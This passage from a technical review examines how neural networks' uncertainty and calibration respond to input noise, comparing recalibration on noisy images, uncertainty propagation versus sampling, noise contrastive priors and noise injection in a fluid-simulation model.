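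A different design can avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities approach an even split far from the data if each logit is a weighted sum of bell curves centred on the training points. For example, suppose there are ten classes, the curves have the form exp(−r²), where r is the distance to a training point, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 10 in total. Every class probability is then within 0.01 of 0.1 when the input is at least 2.2 units from the nearest training point. Hein and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

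These results show that training can correct a network's extrapolation where the training data include suitable examples. The noise images contained no objects, so the results provide little evidence about confidence on a noisy photograph of a coat. A network could learn to recognise empty noise and still be fully confident when it misclassifies a coat at σ = 0.5.

*Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to that case by adding noise to real inputs. At each step, the model trains normally on the original batch and also learns to output a wide distribution for a noisy copy of it. Mixed-noise training instead pairs the noisy copy with the original label, so the two methods lead to similar outputs only when the noise removes most of the information about the label. The paper reports that its method prevented overfitting outside the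 training data and helped in active learning, where the model's uncertainty guides the choice of the next examples to label. Neither result shows whether uncertainty rises by the right amount under another kind of noise.

### Recalibration at several noise levels

Temperature scaling uses one τ for every input, so it cannot suit all noise levels. In the two-class example, a network trained only at σ = 0.5 needs τ = 1 at that level but τ = 4 at σ = 1, where its log-odds are 8x but should be 2x. Fitting τ to equal numbers of examples from both levels gives about 2.6. Mean confidence is then 0.91 at σ = 0.5, where accuracy is 0.98, and 0.89 at σ = 1, where accuracy is 0.84.

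The usual practice is to fit τ on clean images only. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, showed that networks recalibrated this way become increasingly overconfident as images get worse. Their remedy changes only the held-out images:

1. Choose ten accuracies, evenly spaced from the network's accuracy on clean held-out images down to guessing.
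2. For each one, find the strength of Gaussian noise that lowers accuracy to that value.
3. Pool the ten resulting copies of the held-out set.
4. Fit the recalibration method to the pool.

They applied this to temperature scaling and to isotonic regression, which maps confidence to accuracy with a step function that never decreases. They tested with other kinds of damage: rotation, shear, shifts and zoom for CIFAR-10, and blur, weather, digital effects and other noise for ImageNet. The table gives the mean ECE in percentage points for four of the 11 networks.

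| Network | No recalibration | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, clean images | Isotonic, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |

Tomani and colleagues write that noisy held-out images gave better results for every architecture. This is true of isotonic regression, but temperature scaling got worse on the two ImageNet networks shown here, and its ECE on VGG-19 doubled.

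These values pool ten strengths of each kind of damage, so errors of opposite sign could cancel. Tomani and colleagues also plotted ECE by strength for ImageNet. Temperature scaling fitted on noisy images worked well under heavy damage, but it left confidence on clean images about as badly calibrated as it was without recalibration. Isotonic regression kept ECE low throughout.

A step function can do better because it can correct some confidences more than others. Suppose a two-class network outputs log-odds of 5 on clean images, a confidence of 0.99, and is right 99% of the time. On noisy images it outputs log-odds of 1.5, a confidence of 0.82, and is right 55% of the time. Correcting the confidence on noisy images requires τ = 7.5, which would also lower the confidence on clean images to 0.66. A step function can map 0.82 to 0.55 and leave 0.99 unchanged.

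Recalibration works only if confidence already falls somewhat with noise, so it may help least with networks whose confidence changes least with noise. A correction that also uses an estimate of the noise level σ would not have this limit.

The method takes little computation, since the network needs no retraining and only has to process ten copies of the held-out set. Isotonic regression can change a few predictions, although Tomani and colleagues saw only minor changes in accuracy on ImageNet. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, isotonic regression on noisy images had the lower ECE, but its negative log-likelihood was 2.93, compared with 2.65 for temperature scaling. One likely reason is that a step function can give a class almost no probability, which the log-likelihood penalises heavily when that class is correct.

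### Imposing σ after training

If a network ignores a stated σ, the user can still account for it by calculating how the uncertainty passes through the network. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues compared two ways of doing this.

First-order propagation treats the network as a straight line near the measured value μ. The output keeps the mean f(μ), and its variance is the input variance multiplied by the squared slope. With several inputs and outputs, the covariance is

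$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = J\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,J^{\top}$$

where J contains the slopes of every output with respect to every input. Monte Carlo sampling draws many inputs from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, runs each through the network, and takes the mean and variance of the logits. In both cases, the final class probabilities are an average of softmax outputs over logits drawn with that mean and variance.

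A two-class network might have log-odds of 4x for inputs x between −1 and 1, and constant log-odds of −4 below that range and 4 above it. At a measured value of 1.2 the slope is zero, so propagation gives log-odds of exactly 4 and a confidence of 0.98 for any σ. With σ = 1, five sampled inputs might be −0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.7. Their log-odds are −1.2, 2.8, 4, 4 and 4, with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 2.3, and the confidence is 0.83. At σ = 0.1, nearly all samples stay on the flat part, so sampling and propagation agree.

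Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues trained small networks on Two Moons with noise at σ = 0.1, then applied sampling and propagation at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With sampling, the boundary between the classes became ragged and lost its shape as σ rose. Sampling averages over the neighbourhood of the measured value, which can move the boundary, and using a limited number of samples makes it ragged. With propagation the boundary stayed clear, which the formula guarantees because the mean f(μ) does not depend on σ. The clear boundary is therefore not evidence of better predictions, though Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues count it as an advantage.

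The methods also differed in which part of the uncertainty rose with σ. With sampling, it was the part attributed to the input. With propagation, that part hardly changed and the part attributed to the model rose instead. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues conclude that input uncertainty becomes model uncertainty as it passes through the network. A simpler explanation may be the way they calculate the two parts. They define the input's part as the variance between the means for different input samples, and the model's part as the average variance within a sample. Propagation has no input samples, only repeated runs of the network, for example with different dropout. If they applied the same formulas to those runs, the labels would be reversed, because the first formula would measure disagreement between versions of the model and the second would measure the propagated input uncertainty.

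Propagation takes much less computation than sampling. With 20 dropout runs per prediction and 100 input samples, sampling takes 2,000 runs of the network, while propagation takes 20 runs plus the calculation of the slopes.

Neither method accounts for which clean values are plausible. In the two-class example, clean values are always +1 or −1, and a network trained on them might switch sharply at zero. For a measurement of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, sampling around 0.5 would then give the positive class 84% of the time, but the correct probability is 98%. Imposing σ makes confidence respond to noise, but the response can be too weak, as on the flat part of the first example, or too strong, as here. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues report uncertainty maps but not accuracy or ECE, so their results do not show which error was more common.

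### Wider intervals in a fluid simulation

A regression study from June 2026, *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Zeng, Ahmed and colleagues), found that noise in training can also widen a network's uncertainty directly. The study used a simplified fluid simulation that tracks ten coefficients instead of the whole flow. The simulation runs fast but drifts away from the accurate solution. At each time step, a generative network takes the simulation's prediction and outputs a probability distribution for the correction needed. Repeating the whole simulation 200 times with random draws from these distributions gives an interval for each coefficient.

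In a simulation of two merging vortices, the average prediction was accurate but the intervals were far too narrow. Zeng and colleagues suggest this happened because the network had trained on single steps that started from accurate values, whereas in use its errors accumulate over 400 steps. To imitate those errors, they added Gaussian noise to the network's input during training and trained a separate network at each of four noise levels.

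| Training noise | Intervals | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Far too narrow | Accurate |
| 5% | Still too narrow | Accurate |
| 10% | Much better | Slightly less accurate for the fast-changing coefficients |
| 15% | Closest to the intended coverage | As at 10%, with somewhat larger deviations |
| 20% | Slightly too wide | Noticeably less accurate |

Coverage of the 95% intervals rose with every increase in noise. Zeng and colleagues recommend 10% or 15% noise, which also gave the best log-likelihoods.

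The intervals widened because a noisy input could have come from several true states that need different corrections, so predicting a wider distribution lowers the likelihood loss. In image classifiers, training with noise can raise confidence on noisy inputs, since the object often remains recognisable. Both outcomes fit the theory that a network learns how much information about the answer remains in the noisy input.

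Zeng and colleagues tested one flow at one Reynolds number, which measures the strength of inertia relative to viscosity. Their training data covered 381 of the 401 time steps in the test, and they compared the noise levels on the same simulation. They acknowledge that a new flow might need a different noise level. Each level tried also requires training a new network.

### Tests under unfamiliar noise

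The remedies differ in how far their tests went beyond the conditions used to train or tune them.

| Remedy | Training or tuning conditions | Conditions left out of training | Measured there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened labels | Cropped pictures | New photographs and partly covered objects, but no separate noise levels | ECE on the new photographs, accuracy on the covered objects |
| Low confidence on noise images | Blurred noise without objects | Altered noise and other image sets | Confidence |
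| Recalibration on noisy images | Gaussian noise at ten levels | Other kinds of damage at ten strengths | Accuracy and ECE |
| Propagation and sampling | Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | Maps of uncertainty |
| Noise in the fluid model's training | One of four noise levels per network | The simulation's own accumulated errors, but no other level of added noise | Error and coverage |

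Only propagation and sampling were tested on higher levels of the same Gaussian noise, and those tests did not measure calibration. Recalibration has the best evidence of transferring to other kinds of corruption. However, its ten tuning levels already ranged from clean images to images so noisy that the network was guessing, which left no stronger Gaussian noise to test.

A useful next experiment would take a classifier trained on several noise levels, fit isotonic regression to its confidence at some values of σ, and test the calibration at others. If calibration remained poor at the new values, adding an estimate of σ as an input to the recalibration would show whether the problem was missing information about the noise or the step function that isotonic regression fits.
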